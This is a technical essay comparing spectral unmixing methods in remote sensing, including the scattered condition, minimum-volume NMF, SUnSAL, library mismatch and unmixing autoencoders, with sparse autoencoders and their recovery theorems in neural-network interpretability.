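The sufficiently scattered condition describes how far the pixels have to spread. If each pixel is plotted by its abundances instead of its spectrum, three materials form an equilateral triangle with a pure material at each corner. A rubber band stretched around the pixels has to enclose the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. A second, technical requirement excludes borderline cases in which a rotated triangle would fit equally well. The 80:20 pixels meet the condition, but the band around the 60:40 pixels cuts through the circle. The cutoff is a mixture of two thirds to one third.

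With more materials, the circle becomes a ball that touches every facet of the simplex. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes the same condition without the sum-to-one constraint. The ball is then a slice through an "ice-cream cone" that touches every facet of the nonnegative region, and mixtures of the data have to cover this cone. Under the pure-pixel assumption, they would have to cover the whole region. In symbols, the cone contains every vector x for which

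x_1 + … + x_p ≥ √(p − 1) × ‖x‖

*Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) states the theorem for data that are exactly the product of a nonnegative endmember matrix M and a nonnegative abundance matrix H, where H is sufficiently scattered. Among all exact nonnegative factorisations with the same number of components, the one with the smallest det(MᵀM), which measures squared volume, is the true one, up to the order of the components. The proof in *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (2019) also requires the data matrix to have rank p, the number of endmembers, so no endmember can be a linear combination of the others.

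This version fixes the scale by making each spectrum's entries add up to 1, so the abundances can have any total. According to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), nonnegativity alone gives a unique answer if both matrices are sufficiently scattered. But a scattered matrix needs many zeros, and reflectance spectra rarely contain any, so the method also has to minimize volume.

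Lin and colleagues measure a pixel's purity by the length of its abundance vector, which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√p for an equal mixture of all p endmembers. For three or more endmembers without noise, they prove that exact recovery is impossible unless some pixel's purity exceeds 1/√(p − 1), the purity of an equal mixture of all but one endmember. Recovery is certain if the pixels spread beyond this level in every direction the simplex allows. With four or more endmembers, it's enough that for every ordered pair, some pixel contains only those two and more of the first than the second, even if only by 51 to 49. Six endmembers would need 30 such pixels. With two endmembers, the method has no advantage over looking for pure pixels, because the smallest line segment around the data ends at the true spectra only if both appear pure.

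These results assume no noise and a known p. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) addresses noise, using a modified form of the condition. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) points out that the region the data must cover shrinks geometrically as the number of endmembers grows, which makes the condition easier to meet in that respect.

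Checking the condition is NP-hard too, but Gillis and Luce found it feasible for typical scenes. They first test whether the centre of every facet lies within the region the pixels cover. If so, a general-purpose solver searches for any part of the cone the pixels miss. They fitted a minimum-volume factorisation to five standard scenes, and checking the estimated abundances took less than 15 seconds per scene. Jasper Ridge, Urban and San Diego airport passed, with four, six and seven endmembers. Samson failed the first test, and Terrain passed it but failed the second.

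If the check passes, no other factorisation of the fitted data is as small. The fitted spectra may still not belong to real materials, because the check uses the estimated abundances rather than the true ones. If the check fails, the spectra can still be right, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Samson image failed the check, yet even the pure-pixel method SiVM came close to its reference spectra.

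When a scene has too few pixels near its facets, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. MiSiSUn, a method that Rasti, Koirala and Scheunders (2026), in *MiSiSUn*, introduced for such scenes, takes it from a library of known spectra. Each endmember has to be a weighted average of library spectra, and the method minimises

½ × (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (squared distances of the endmembers from the image's mean spectrum)

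The second term replaces the volume and is easier to compute. It pulls the corners inwards, but too large a λ would pull all the endmembers towards the mean. On simulated scenes, Rasti and colleagues report gains of 1 to more than 3 decibels over other library-based methods. A gain of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error. For a real scene, they could only compare the resulting maps with a geological map by eye.

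### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Minimum volume can't be applied directly to superposed features. If there are more directions than dimensions, some are combinations of others, so det(MᵀM) is zero for every possible dictionary and minimising it can't select one. For the pentagon, MᵀM is a 5-by-5 matrix of rank 2, so its determinant is zero whether the five directions are right or wrong.

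Theorems about sparse autoencoders therefore need other assumptions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), recent recovery results are analogues of older work on dictionary learning and rely on specific assumptions about the data. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much those assumptions vary.

The closest relative of the scattered condition comes from Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Their data are x = A s, where s holds the strengths of the sources (their term for the components) and the columns of A are the sources' directions. An autoencoder with nonnegative hidden units has to reconstruct x exactly while keeping its activity and its weights small:

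minimise (mean squared activity) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

They prove that each hidden unit responds to at most one source, and every source has a unit that responds to it, if and only if the sources are "tightly scattered". Sources are tightly scattered when the convex hull of their strengths contains a certain ellipse and touches it only along the axes. The ellipse depends on the angles between the columns of A and on the correlations between sources.

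If the sources are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the ellipse's half-width along each axis is the distance from that source's mean to the nearer end of its range. Suppose two sources vary independently between −1 and 1. Their values fill a square, which contains the circle of radius 1, so the autoencoder recovers them. If their values fill a diamond with corners at −1 and 1 on each axis, the circle extends beyond the diamond and the autoencoder fails to recover them. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, so the optimal code uses the turned axes, and each unit responds to a mixture of the two sources.

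This criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and Dorrell and colleagues believe it is the first such criterion for this kind of factorisation. But it requires linearly independent directions and fewer sources than dimensions, so it excludes superposition. The autoencoder also lacks the usual SAE's sparsity penalty and thresholds.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows more features than dimensions. It assumes that each feature is active independently with the same probability, and it analyses an SAE that has no offsets and uses the same weights to encode and decode. As that probability approaches zero, the true directions become optimal, and they are the only optimal solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. In this limit, nearly all non-empty activations are pure tokens, because they have only one active feature.

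Away from this limit, active features interfere with each other. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 largely cancel, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In another, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

The theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. This severely limits the number of directions, to at most 2d in d dimensions (for instance, every axis and its opposite). The requirement excludes even the pentagon, whose neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.309.

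Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a result without this limit and without assuming that the number of features is known. Their main conditions are:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature isn't negligibly weak when it is present.
- For any two features, the share of one's occurrences in which the other is also active is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
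- The cosine similarity between any two directions is close to zero.

Any dictionary that meets these conditions and reproduces the data contains approximations of the true directions, up to order and scale. It may also split a feature into several atoms, but a weighted sum of those atoms gives back the original direction. The true dictionary is the smallest such dictionary. The proof doesn't need pure tokens because, for each feature, it constructs a linear combination of activations in which the other features nearly cancel out.

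In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

A second theorem shows that a simplified version of the team's training algorithm aligns at least one latent with every feature if the directions are random and the features are about equally common. With 384 features, three active at a time, and latents that fire on 1% of samples, this guarantee requires about 384 million latents. In the simulations, three or fewer latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a simplification in the proof, which treats latents as if they learned independently. In real training, once one latent has learned a feature, training pushes the others toward it less strongly.

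Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, aim instead for SAEs that are nearly identifiable, meaning that two separate training runs on unlimited data would produce almost the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from order and sign. Near-identifiability doesn't guarantee that the atoms are the network's true features, but if two runs disagree, at least one has missed them.

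A stable dictionary provably isn't enough to determine which atoms are active. For some dictionaries, for any sparse encoder there is another that reconstructs the data equally well with different active atoms. The pentagon's collision, where features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2, is a simple case.

Their positive theorem has three main conditions besides low reconstruction error. The central one applies to the atoms active in either of two randomly chosen samples. Any combination of these atoms must have nearly the same squared length as its list of coefficients:

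(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖D z‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary and z the list of coefficients. This holds with δ = 0 if the atoms are at right angles and have length 1. The active atoms must also occur in varied combinations, so that any atom is sometimes the only one that two samples share. Finally, their coefficients must vary independently enough to fill a volume. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, and the difference between them goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

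### What takes the place of volume

The theorems differ greatly in how many features they allow. For activations with 512 dimensions, as in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, their assumptions imply these limits:

| Result | Most features in 512 dimensions | What rules out other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 512 | Smallest volume, with pixels near every facet |
| Dorrell and colleagues | 511 | Lowest cost, with sources that fill out their ranges |
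| Cui and colleagues | 1,024 | Almost never more than one active feature |
| Chen and colleagues | No fixed limit | Directions nearly at right angles, and rare co-occurrence |
| Nelson and colleagues | No fixed limit | Atoms nearly at right angles wherever they occur, in varied combinations |

Sparse features would easily provide enough points on the simplex's facets. A pixel lies on a facet when a material is absent, and in the five scenes that Gillis and Luce tested, 40 to 53% of the estimated abundances were zero. If 20 of 4,096 features are active on each token, more than 99% of the coefficients are zero. The obstacle to fitting the smallest simplex is that the feature directions aren't linearly independent.

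Both approaches nevertheless locate a component where flat pieces of the data meet. In unmixing, these pieces are the facets, each of which lacks one material, and a corner is where the facets containing it meet. In an overcomplete dictionary, the pieces are much smaller, each containing only the few features active together. Suppose that feature 1 sometimes appears with only feature 2 and sometimes with only feature 3. If the three directions are linearly independent, the two groups of activations lie in different planes that meet along the direction of feature 1, so no pure token is needed to find it. This is why varied combinations matter in the theorem of Nelson and colleagues.

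In spectral unmixing, most pixels may lie in the interior of the simplex, so an algorithm has to infer the facets from the outer edge of the data, which it does by minimising the simplex's volume. In a neural network, if few features are active, every activation already lies on a small piece spanned by a few feature directions, but we don't know which activations lie on the same piece. Feature directions nearly at right angles help because they prevent different small sets of features from producing the same activation.

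Neither approach can handle a feature that never appears without another. For example, a feature for French legal terms co-occurs with the feature for French 100% of the time, far above the limit that Chen and colleagues set. The scattered condition also fails, because no point on the facet where French is absent contains any of the legal feature. Hierarchies like this are probably common in language, so the assumption that they don't occur may be the least realistic one in these theorems.

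### Checking the assumptions on real activations

Some of the assumptions can be measured, but only with the SAE whose reliability is in question. Gillis and Luce's check of a scene is circular in the same way, but the problem is worse for an SAE that fixes the number of active latents. If it allows 40 per activation, its coefficients will be sparse whatever the network does.

An SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time can't meet the co-occurrence condition, however the latents are arranged. When one latent is active, a given other latent is also active about 1% of the time on average. The condition requires this share to be far below 1/√n, which is 1.6% here, even for the most strongly associated pair. With a million latents, the average falls to 0.004% and the limit to 0.1%, but closely related features would still exceed the limit.

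Nelson and colleagues measured how close SAE atoms are to perpendicular, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. The score for each input covers the 80 atoms with the largest coefficients before the cutoff, and is zero if all 80 are at right angles to each other. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.183, while random directions would score about 0.103, so the learned atoms overlap more than random ones would. A version that allows negative coefficients and penalizes this overlap scored 0.114.

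These scores are averages, but the theorem depends on the worst combination of atoms. Random matrix theory suggests that even 80 random directions in 768 dimensions have a δ of about 0.75. Some combinations would then have about 1.75 times the squared length they would have if the atoms were perpendicular, and others less than half.

Reconstruction error is a bigger problem. The theorem's guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero, but the standard SAE's mean squared error was 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1. On synthetic data, one of the team's improved versions reduced the error to 0.001, and the active atoms in two runs overlapped by 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, the same version had an error of 0.148 and an overlap of only 37.5%.

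Checking the scattered condition directly is impractical for thousands of features. In the synthetic tests by Gillis and Luce, many cases with only 20 components exceeded the five-minute time limit. The check should be feasible in a small subspace, such as one that separates languages. If the features' directions are linearly independent there, the simplex's volume is meaningful again, and text that mixes two languages could replace pure tokens. An analyst would first need to rescale the activations to a common total, as with unevenly lit pixels. The analyst could then fit the smallest simplex, using a soft constraint like SISAL's because the other active features would act as noise, and run the check on the estimated strengths.

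## Sparse unmixing with a library of known spectra

Laboratories have measured the spectra of hundreds of minerals and other materials and published them as libraries. Sparse unmixing uses such a library instead of estimating endmembers from the image. It looks for the few library spectra that reproduce each pixel when mixed in the right proportions. It is the unmixing problem closest to superposition, because a library can hold more spectra than the sensor has bands, while each pixel contains only a few materials.

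In *Alternating Direction Algorithms for Constrained Sparse Regression*, Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo (2010) introduced SUnSAL, which became the standard algorithm for sparse unmixing. They tested it on 498 mineral spectra from the US Geological Survey (USGS) library, in 224 bands. Iordache, Bioucas-Dias and Plaza (2011) studied sparse unmixing in detail.

Let D be the library, with one spectrum per column, and let a hold one abundance for each spectrum. The model is still y = D a + w, but it now has 224 equations for 498 unknowns. The direct approach is to look for the shortest list of spectra that fits the pixel. This is NP-hard, and there are about 250 billion ways to choose just five spectra from 498. The usual substitute for the number of spectra is the L1 norm, ‖a‖₁:

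minimise ‖a‖₁

subject to ‖D a − y‖ ≤ δ and a ≥ 0

where δ is the error that the analyst tolerates. An equivalent form puts the two goals into one formula:

minimise ½ ‖D a − y‖² + λ ‖a‖₁, subject to a ≥ 0

Apart from the ½, this is the loss of an early SAE with the dictionary already known.

### How SUnSAL works

SUnSAL works with two copies of the abundances. The copy a fits the pixel, and the copy u is nonnegative and sparse. A third vector, v, accumulates the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

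a ← (DᵀD + ρI)⁻¹ (Dᵀy + ρ(u + v))

u ← max(0, a − v − λ/ρ)

v ← v − (a − u)

The first step is a least-squares fit with a penalty for distance from u + v, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The second subtracts λ/ρ from every coefficient and replaces negative results with zero. If λ/ρ is 0.1, for example, values of 0.35, 0.06 and −0.20 become 0.25, 0 and 0. The third step changes v so that the next round brings the two copies closer together. The rounds converge to the best solution for any positive ρ.

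The matrix inverse in the first step is the same for every pixel, so the computer calculates it only once. On the USGS library, SUnSAL took 0.13 seconds, while a standard MATLAB solver took between 22 and 47 seconds.

### The conflict with the sum-to-one constraint

The L1 norm of nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1 is always 1, as in the pentagon example, so an L1 penalty can't favour sparse coefficients. For the penalty to have any effect, the analyst has to drop the sum-to-one constraint.

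Minimising the L1 norm can miss a material that is present. For the toy pixel P, with A, B and C as the library, it selects the exact solution that uses only A and C, and leaves out B, which covers 30% of the pixel. This is partly because C is brighter than B, so a smaller coefficient has the same effect, but scaling all three spectra to the same length first wouldn't change the outcome in this case.

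Real sensors have many more bands than a pixel has materials, so sparse answers are much safer there than in the toy example. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues report that the penalised problem often gives better results than least squares with the sum-to-one constraint, because real pixels rarely satisfy that constraint exactly. Rasti and colleagues object that dropping the constraint breaks the physical model. Some methods keep both the constraint and a sparsity penalty by using a different penalty, such as the sum of the square roots of the abundances. This sum is 1 for a pure pixel and 2 for an equal mixture of four materials, so it still favours sparsity when the abundances add up to 1. But it makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can get stuck in a poor solution.

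### Near-duplicate spectra

The mutual coherence of a dictionary, written μ here, is the largest absolute cosine between two of its atoms. A standard guarantee from compressed sensing states that minimising the L1 norm recovers k active atoms exactly, without noise, if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

Many minerals have almost the same spectrum. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues pruned the USGS library to 342 spectra at least 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) apart, but two of those spectra could still have a cosine of up to 0.9988. At that coherence, the bound on the number of materials is 1.0006, so the guarantee covers only pure pixels. To cover mixtures of two materials, the coherence would have to be below 1/3, which means every pair of spectra would have to be more than 70 degrees apart.

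The guarantee covers the worst case, and the method does much better in practice. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues made mixtures from a subset of the library whose closest spectra were less than 4 degrees apart. Without noise, SUnSAL recovered the abundances almost perfectly for up to 20 materials per pixel. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, the squared error was at most about a tenth of the squared signal for up to five materials, which they consider good enough to be useful. They tuned λ by hand for the best result, which is impossible on a real image because the abundances are unknown.

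Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo measured the effect of similar spectra more directly by comparing the USGS library with a random library of 400 atoms in 200 dimensions. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the recovered signal-to-error ratio was 32 decibels with the random library but only 6 with the USGS library, where the squared error was about a quarter of the squared signal. They expect real errors to come mostly from the model rather than the detector, so they used noise that was smooth across neighbouring bands, which is easier to mistake for a spectrum.

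Requiring nonnegative coefficients also helps. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues cite a theorem that if a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution exists, it is the only nonnegative solution, provided that some weighting of the bands gives every spectrum a positive total. As with the rescaling of unevenly lit pixels, reflectance spectra meet this condition. The pentagon's directions don't, because raising all five coefficients by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. A dictionary of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would almost certainly fail for the same reason. An SAE's coefficients are also nonnegative, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the only solution.

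Analysts also try to reduce the coherence or add information. The simplest approach is to remove one of each pair of similar spectra from the library. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* warns that this can remove a material that is in the scene, especially if its spectrum is a scaled version of another. Analysts can also use the image to prune the library, keeping only the spectra that lie close to the low-dimensional subspace containing the pixels.

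Other methods combine information from many pixels. A spatial penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discourages solutions that alternate between two similar minerals from pixel to pixel. A collaborative penalty treats each library spectrum's abundances across the image as a vector and sums the lengths of these vectors. If two pixels each contain 50% of some mineral, assigning them to two near-duplicate spectra gives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while assigning both to the same spectrum gives √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The second solution has the lower penalty, so the image as a whole ends up with fewer materials. According to *A Dual Symmetric Gauss-Seidel Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2019), the spatial penalty can improve unmixing significantly, although the original algorithm for it has no proof of convergence. Group penalties apply a similar idea within one pixel,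 to sets of related library spectra.

A language model's tokens also have neighbours, and a feature for French or legal text probably stays active over many of them. A penalty across a document could therefore help choose between similar latents, though it would suit topic features better than features that fire on a single word.

### Laboratory spectra and field spectra

Sparse unmixing assumes that the library contains the spectra in the scene, but a laboratory sample may be drier, cleaner or better lit than the same material outdoors. Errors in the atmospheric correction add further differences. These differences are called library mismatch.

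Suppose the library's version of B is 20% too bright, at (0.36, 0.24). Pixel P still has an exact solution that meets the sum-to-one constraint, but its abundances are about 0.53, 0.36 and 0.12 instead of the true 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The error in B's brightness lowers C's estimated abundance by two fifths, even though C's spectrum is correct and the reconstruction error is zero. Without the constraint, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2 would also be an exact solution, with an error only in B's abundance, but the algorithm would need some other criterion to select it.

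One remedy for the mismatch is to estimate a correction factor for each band along with the abundances. The sum-to-one constraint then rules out the trivial solution of scaling everything to zero. Another remedy is to let each library spectrum shift slightly. SUnAA (2023) builds each endmember as a weighted average of library spectra, and MiSiSUn later did the same with an added penalty. Analysts can also learn the dictionary from the image itself, which removes the mismatch but leaves the learned spectra unlabeled.

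### How library methods ranked

*Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* compares 20 methods from its software package, HySUPP, on three simulated scenes at 30 decibels. The supervised methods first find the endmembers and then estimate their abundances, while the blind methods estimate both together.

| Scene | Library | Supervised | Library-based | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
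| Pure pixels, 5 endmembers | 240 spectra | Very good | Moderate, except SUnAA, the best of all | Competitive if they use the simplex's geometry |
| Pure pixels and spectral variation, 9 endmembers | 240 spectra | Second | Best | Third |
| No pure pixels, 6 endmembers | 498 spectra | Competitive with SISAL | Very poor | Best if they use geometry |

On a real scene of Cuprite, a mining district in Nevada, the library-based maps looked most like the geological map. For one mineral, chalcedony, two of the three library methods did worse than the blind methods, possibly because of mismatch. Members of the team that ran the comparison also developed SUnAA, which did best on the first two scenes, and MiSiCNet, which did best on the third.

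Near-duplicate spectra in the library may explain the very poor result in the third scene just as well as heavy mixing does. The other two scenes used spectra at least 4.44 degrees apart, but the third used a larger library of 498 spectra, and its description mentions no such pruning. The absence of pure pixels elsewhere in the image can't explain the result, because plain SUnSAL treats each pixel separately.

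*Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* concludes from this comparison that, in general, methods that penalise non-sparse abundances perform worse. It calls this a paradox because unmixing output is usually less sparse than hand-labelled maps, yet rewarding sparsity makes the results less accurate. Its own algorithm applies a sparsity penalty during parts of training and reverses the penalty's sign during final tuning.

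The HySUPP results only partly support that conclusion. Library-based methods came first in one of the three scenes, and no experiment compared the same method with and without the penalty. The methods also differed in whether they had to choose among hundreds of fixed spectra or could estimate a handful from the image.

Bioucas-Dias and Figueiredo came closer to a direct test. They compared SUnSAL with a MATLAB solver that solves the same problem with λ set to zero, which removes the penalty. On the USGS library at 30 decibels, the solver reached −7 decibels and SUnSAL reached 6, so the squared error was about 20 times as large without the penalty. The penalty also helped at the two lower noise levels. The simulations favoured the penalty because the abundances were sparse and the library contained the exact spectra. The penalty seems useful for choosing from a large library of accurate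 spectra. In blind unmixing with three to six endmembers, there is less to choose from, and the penalty can distort the endmembers as well as the abundances.

### Solving each activation afresh

An SAE encodes each activation in one pass, which is much faster than solving an optimization problem for each one, as SUnSAL does for each pixel. In the HySUPP timings, SUnSAL took 176 seconds to unmix the 47,750 pixels of the Cuprite image. At that rate, processing the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would take about 11 months, even with a dictionary of only 498 atoms.

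The encoder is less accurate. For example, suppose two atoms in a plane are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If only the first is active, at strength 1, an encoder that uses the atoms as its weights returns 1 and 0.6, although the second reading should be 0. Separate encoder weights of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) fix this. Each weight vector is at right angles to the other atom, so both readings are correct for every combination of strengths.

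A third atom in the plane makes this impossible, because the first atom's encoder weights can't be at right angles to two different directions. In 768 dimensions, a latent's encoder weights can be at right angles to at most 767 independent directions, while a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 4,095 others. A latent that fires alongside enough of them will sometimes give a wrong reading. A solver avoids this by working out new readings for each group of active atoms. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using one shared encoder instead.

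*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) gives a test for the best coefficients once the active atoms are fixed: the remaining error must be at right angles to each of those atoms. The paper notes that the gap between the encoder's coefficients and the best ones can be small for inputs like those in the training data. In its analysis, an SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode, with atoms of length 1 and no offsets, can meet the test on varied inputs only if the atoms that fire together are at right angles. In experiments on Pythia-160M, SAEs with such restrictions reduced the overlap between co-active atoms, while offsets and separate encoder weights allowed more overlap. Some of the geometry in a learned dictionary may therefore come from the encoder rather than from the language model.

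Some designs fall between the two extremes. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Network Inspired by Unfolding an Optimization Problem* (2020) turns the rounds of an iterative solver into the layers of a network. SUnSAL's second step is a ReLU with a negative offset, so each round looks much like an SAE encoder, and a few rounds would let the network adjust each reading to account for the others.

Matching pursuit finds the atom with the largest reading, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the search on what is left. When only (1, 0) is active, it selects that atom and nothing remains, so the false reading of 0.6 never arises. If the two atoms are active at strengths 1 and 0.5, the activation is (1.3, 0.4). Plain matching pursuit assigns 1.3 to the first atom and then 0.32 to the second. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the selected atoms after each choice and recovers 1 and 0.5.

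Matching-pursuit SAEs, which Costa and others proposed in 2025, put this procedure inside the encoder. After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the atom just removed, so the next atom chosen tends to point in a different direction. With 40 active latents, the procedure takes roughly 40 times as much computation as one encoder pass.

Experience with spectra suggests that choosing atoms one at a time is risky. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* cites tests in which SUnSAL outperformed orthogonal matching pursuit. When two similar atoms are active, a third that lies between them can have the largest reading and be chosen by mistake, and refitting doesn't remove it. This happens in the pentagon's collision, where matching pursuit selects feature 2 and stops. A better solver doesn't help here, because an exact L1 solver makes the same mistake.

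Closing the gap completely may also be undesirable, because Bricken and colleagues worry that a stronger solver might find features the language model can't access. Comparing the two kinds of code on the same dictionary would at least show how much of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from the encoder and how much from the atoms.

### The coherence of learned dictionaries

Learned dictionaries seem much less coherent on average than spectral libraries. The score of 0.183 that Nelson and colleagues measured for a standard SAE on Pythia-160M corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.05 between atoms competing for the same input, while random directions would give about 0.04. But mutual coherence depends on the most similar pair, and two latents for variants of one concept could be nearly as close as the spectra of two similar minerals.

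Even without such pairs, the standard guarantee wouldn't cover an SAE. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.19, so the guarantee allows only three active atoms. Even at 0.033, the lowest coherence possible for that many directions, it would allow only 15, and the SAE has 40 active at a time. An ideally spread library of 498 spectra in 224 bands would allow up to ten materials, which is more than most pixels contain. The guarantee fails for the USGS library because its mineral spectra resemble each other, and for the SAE because it has too many atoms and too many of them are active at once.

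Costa and Tolooshams argue that the cosine alone is a poor measure of interference, because atoms that never fire together don't interfere in any reconstruction. They multiply the cosine by how often two atoms are active together and by the average product of their strengths at those times. This measures how active atoms combine, but misses the main problem with spectral libraries, which is that an algorithm can mistake one mineral for another with a nearly identical spectrum. The two minerals may never occur in the same pixel, in which case their measured interference is zero even though they are easy to confuse. Detecting such mistakes requires comparing each active atom with the inactive ones that could have replaced it.

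### Probes as a library

The closest equivalent of a spectral library for a neural network would be a set of directions found from labelled examples. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a text is in French, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The probe's weights give the direction. Each direction in the library would have a name, like the minerals in the USGS library.

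But a probe's weights may not be the right vector to put in the library. Unmixing requires the direction that a feature adds to the activation, while a probe is trained to find the direction that best detects the feature. With the two atoms above, the ideal detector for the first is (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees away from the atom. An alternative is to subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it. This gives the atom's exact direction if the other features are equally common in both groups. If the second feature, at strength 1, appears in 50% of examples with the first and 10% of examples without it, the difference is (1.24, 0.32), about 14 degrees off. Both errors are far larger than the 3 degrees that separate the spectra of similar minerals, although learned atoms are also much farther apart.

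Libraries of feature directions in neural networks probably also have a problem like the mismatch between laboratory and field spectra. Researchers often estimate a direction from short, uniform prompts and then apply it to ordinary text, where the model may represent the same property differently. A library made for one version of a model might also not fit the next version.

Missing entries would probably be the biggest problem. Researchers can only label properties they have thought of, and the remaining features would act as noise. If 30 unlisted features were active at strength 1 in random directions in 768 dimensions, they would add an error of about 0.2 to each listed feature's reading. A spectral library can also be incomplete, but a scene contains a few materials that a geologist can often guess in advance.

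A partial library may be more practical. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* points out that fixing a blind network's decoder weights to known endmembers makes it a supervised method. An SAE could likewise start with some atoms set to labelled directions and learn the rest to account for unlisted features. Training could then let each labelled atom move within a small limit, as some unmixing methods do with library spectra. If an atom always moved to that limit, this would suggest that its labelled direction doesn't match the data.

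## Autoencoders in both fields and the archetypal constraint

Remote-sensing researchers trained sparse autoencoders to unmix pixels years before interpretability researchers adopted them. In an unmixing autoencoder, the encoder turns a pixel's spectrum into abundances, and the decoder multiplies those by a matrix whose columns serve as the endmembers. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the output resembles the input, so this is a form of blind unmixing.

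Ozkan, Kaya and Akar introduced *EndNet* in 2017, six years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. They believed it was the first such network to outperform conventional methods without labelled data. Many others followed, and Palsson and colleagues later compared eleven of them.

EndNet processes a pixel in five steps:

1. It measures the angle between the pixel's spectrum and each of its learned filters, one per endmember, and gives smaller angles higher scores.
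2. It normalises each filter's scores over a batch of pixels and replaces negative results with zero.
3. It keeps the two largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. It divides those two by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. The decoder multiplies them by its columns, the endmembers, and adds up the results.

The third step is the rule that TopK SAEs use, with K = 2. Suppose the normalised scores for three materials are 1, 0.5 and −1. EndNet's abundances are then 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The networks in *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* use a softmax instead, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For the same scores, the abundances are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. They still add up to 1, but none is ever exactly zero.

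| Part | Unmixing autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A pixel's spectrum, or features computed from the image | An activation |
| Middle layer | Abundances, usually 3 to 12 | Latents, from thousands to tens of millions |
| Rule for the middle layer | Nonnegative, total of 1, sometimes sparse | Nonnegative and sparse, any total |
| Decoder columns | Endmembers | Atoms |
| Decoder offset | None in EndNet | Learned |
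| Starting decoder | Often endmembers from another algorithm | Usually random directions |
| Training data | Usually one image | Up to billions of activations |

The middle layer of an unmixing autoencoder is much narrower than its input. For Jasper Ridge, EndNet compresses a spectrum of about 200 bands into four abundances, so a good reconstruction determines the subspace that contains the endmembers. An SAE's middle layer is wider than its input, so it has to rely on sparsity to constrain its feature directions.

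EndNet has no decoder offset because an offset adds the same spectrum to every pixel, and few materials are present everywhere. When Ozkan and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on a scene of Pavia, in Italy, the learned offset resembled one of the scene's materials. An SAE has a better reason to keep an offset, since the average activation of a network is usually not zero.

EndNet's encoder also provides a small test of the amortisation gap. After training, Ozkan and colleagues kept the learned endmembers but re-estimated the abundances with a separate solver, which reduced the abundance error by 16% on the Urban scene, 27% on Jasper Ridge and 32% on Samson. Part of the encoder's error may come from the normalisation step, which behaves differently after training, so the gap due to one-pass encoding alone could be smaller.

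### Starting points and repeated runs

Gradient descent can end in different places depending on the decoder's starting weights. Ozkan and colleagues therefore start EndNet from endmembers that another algorithm has already extracted. They tried two sources: VCA, and an algorithm called DMaxD, which selects spectra that are far apart. On Samson and Urban the choice hardly mattered. On Jasper Ridge, where they ran each version 20 times, it decided whether the network found the road:

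| Starting algorithm | Its own error for the road | Error after training EndNet |
|---|---|---|
| VCA | 29.0° ± 5.3° | 38.4° ± 0.3° |
| DMaxD | 6.1° | 1.1° ± 0.1° |

Training made the initial VCA estimate worse, and the 20 runs ended up almost equally wrong. Ozkan and colleagues note that VCA can overlook materials that cover few pixels. An analyst without a reference spectrum could only compare the runs with each other, and would probably have taken their agreement as a good sign.

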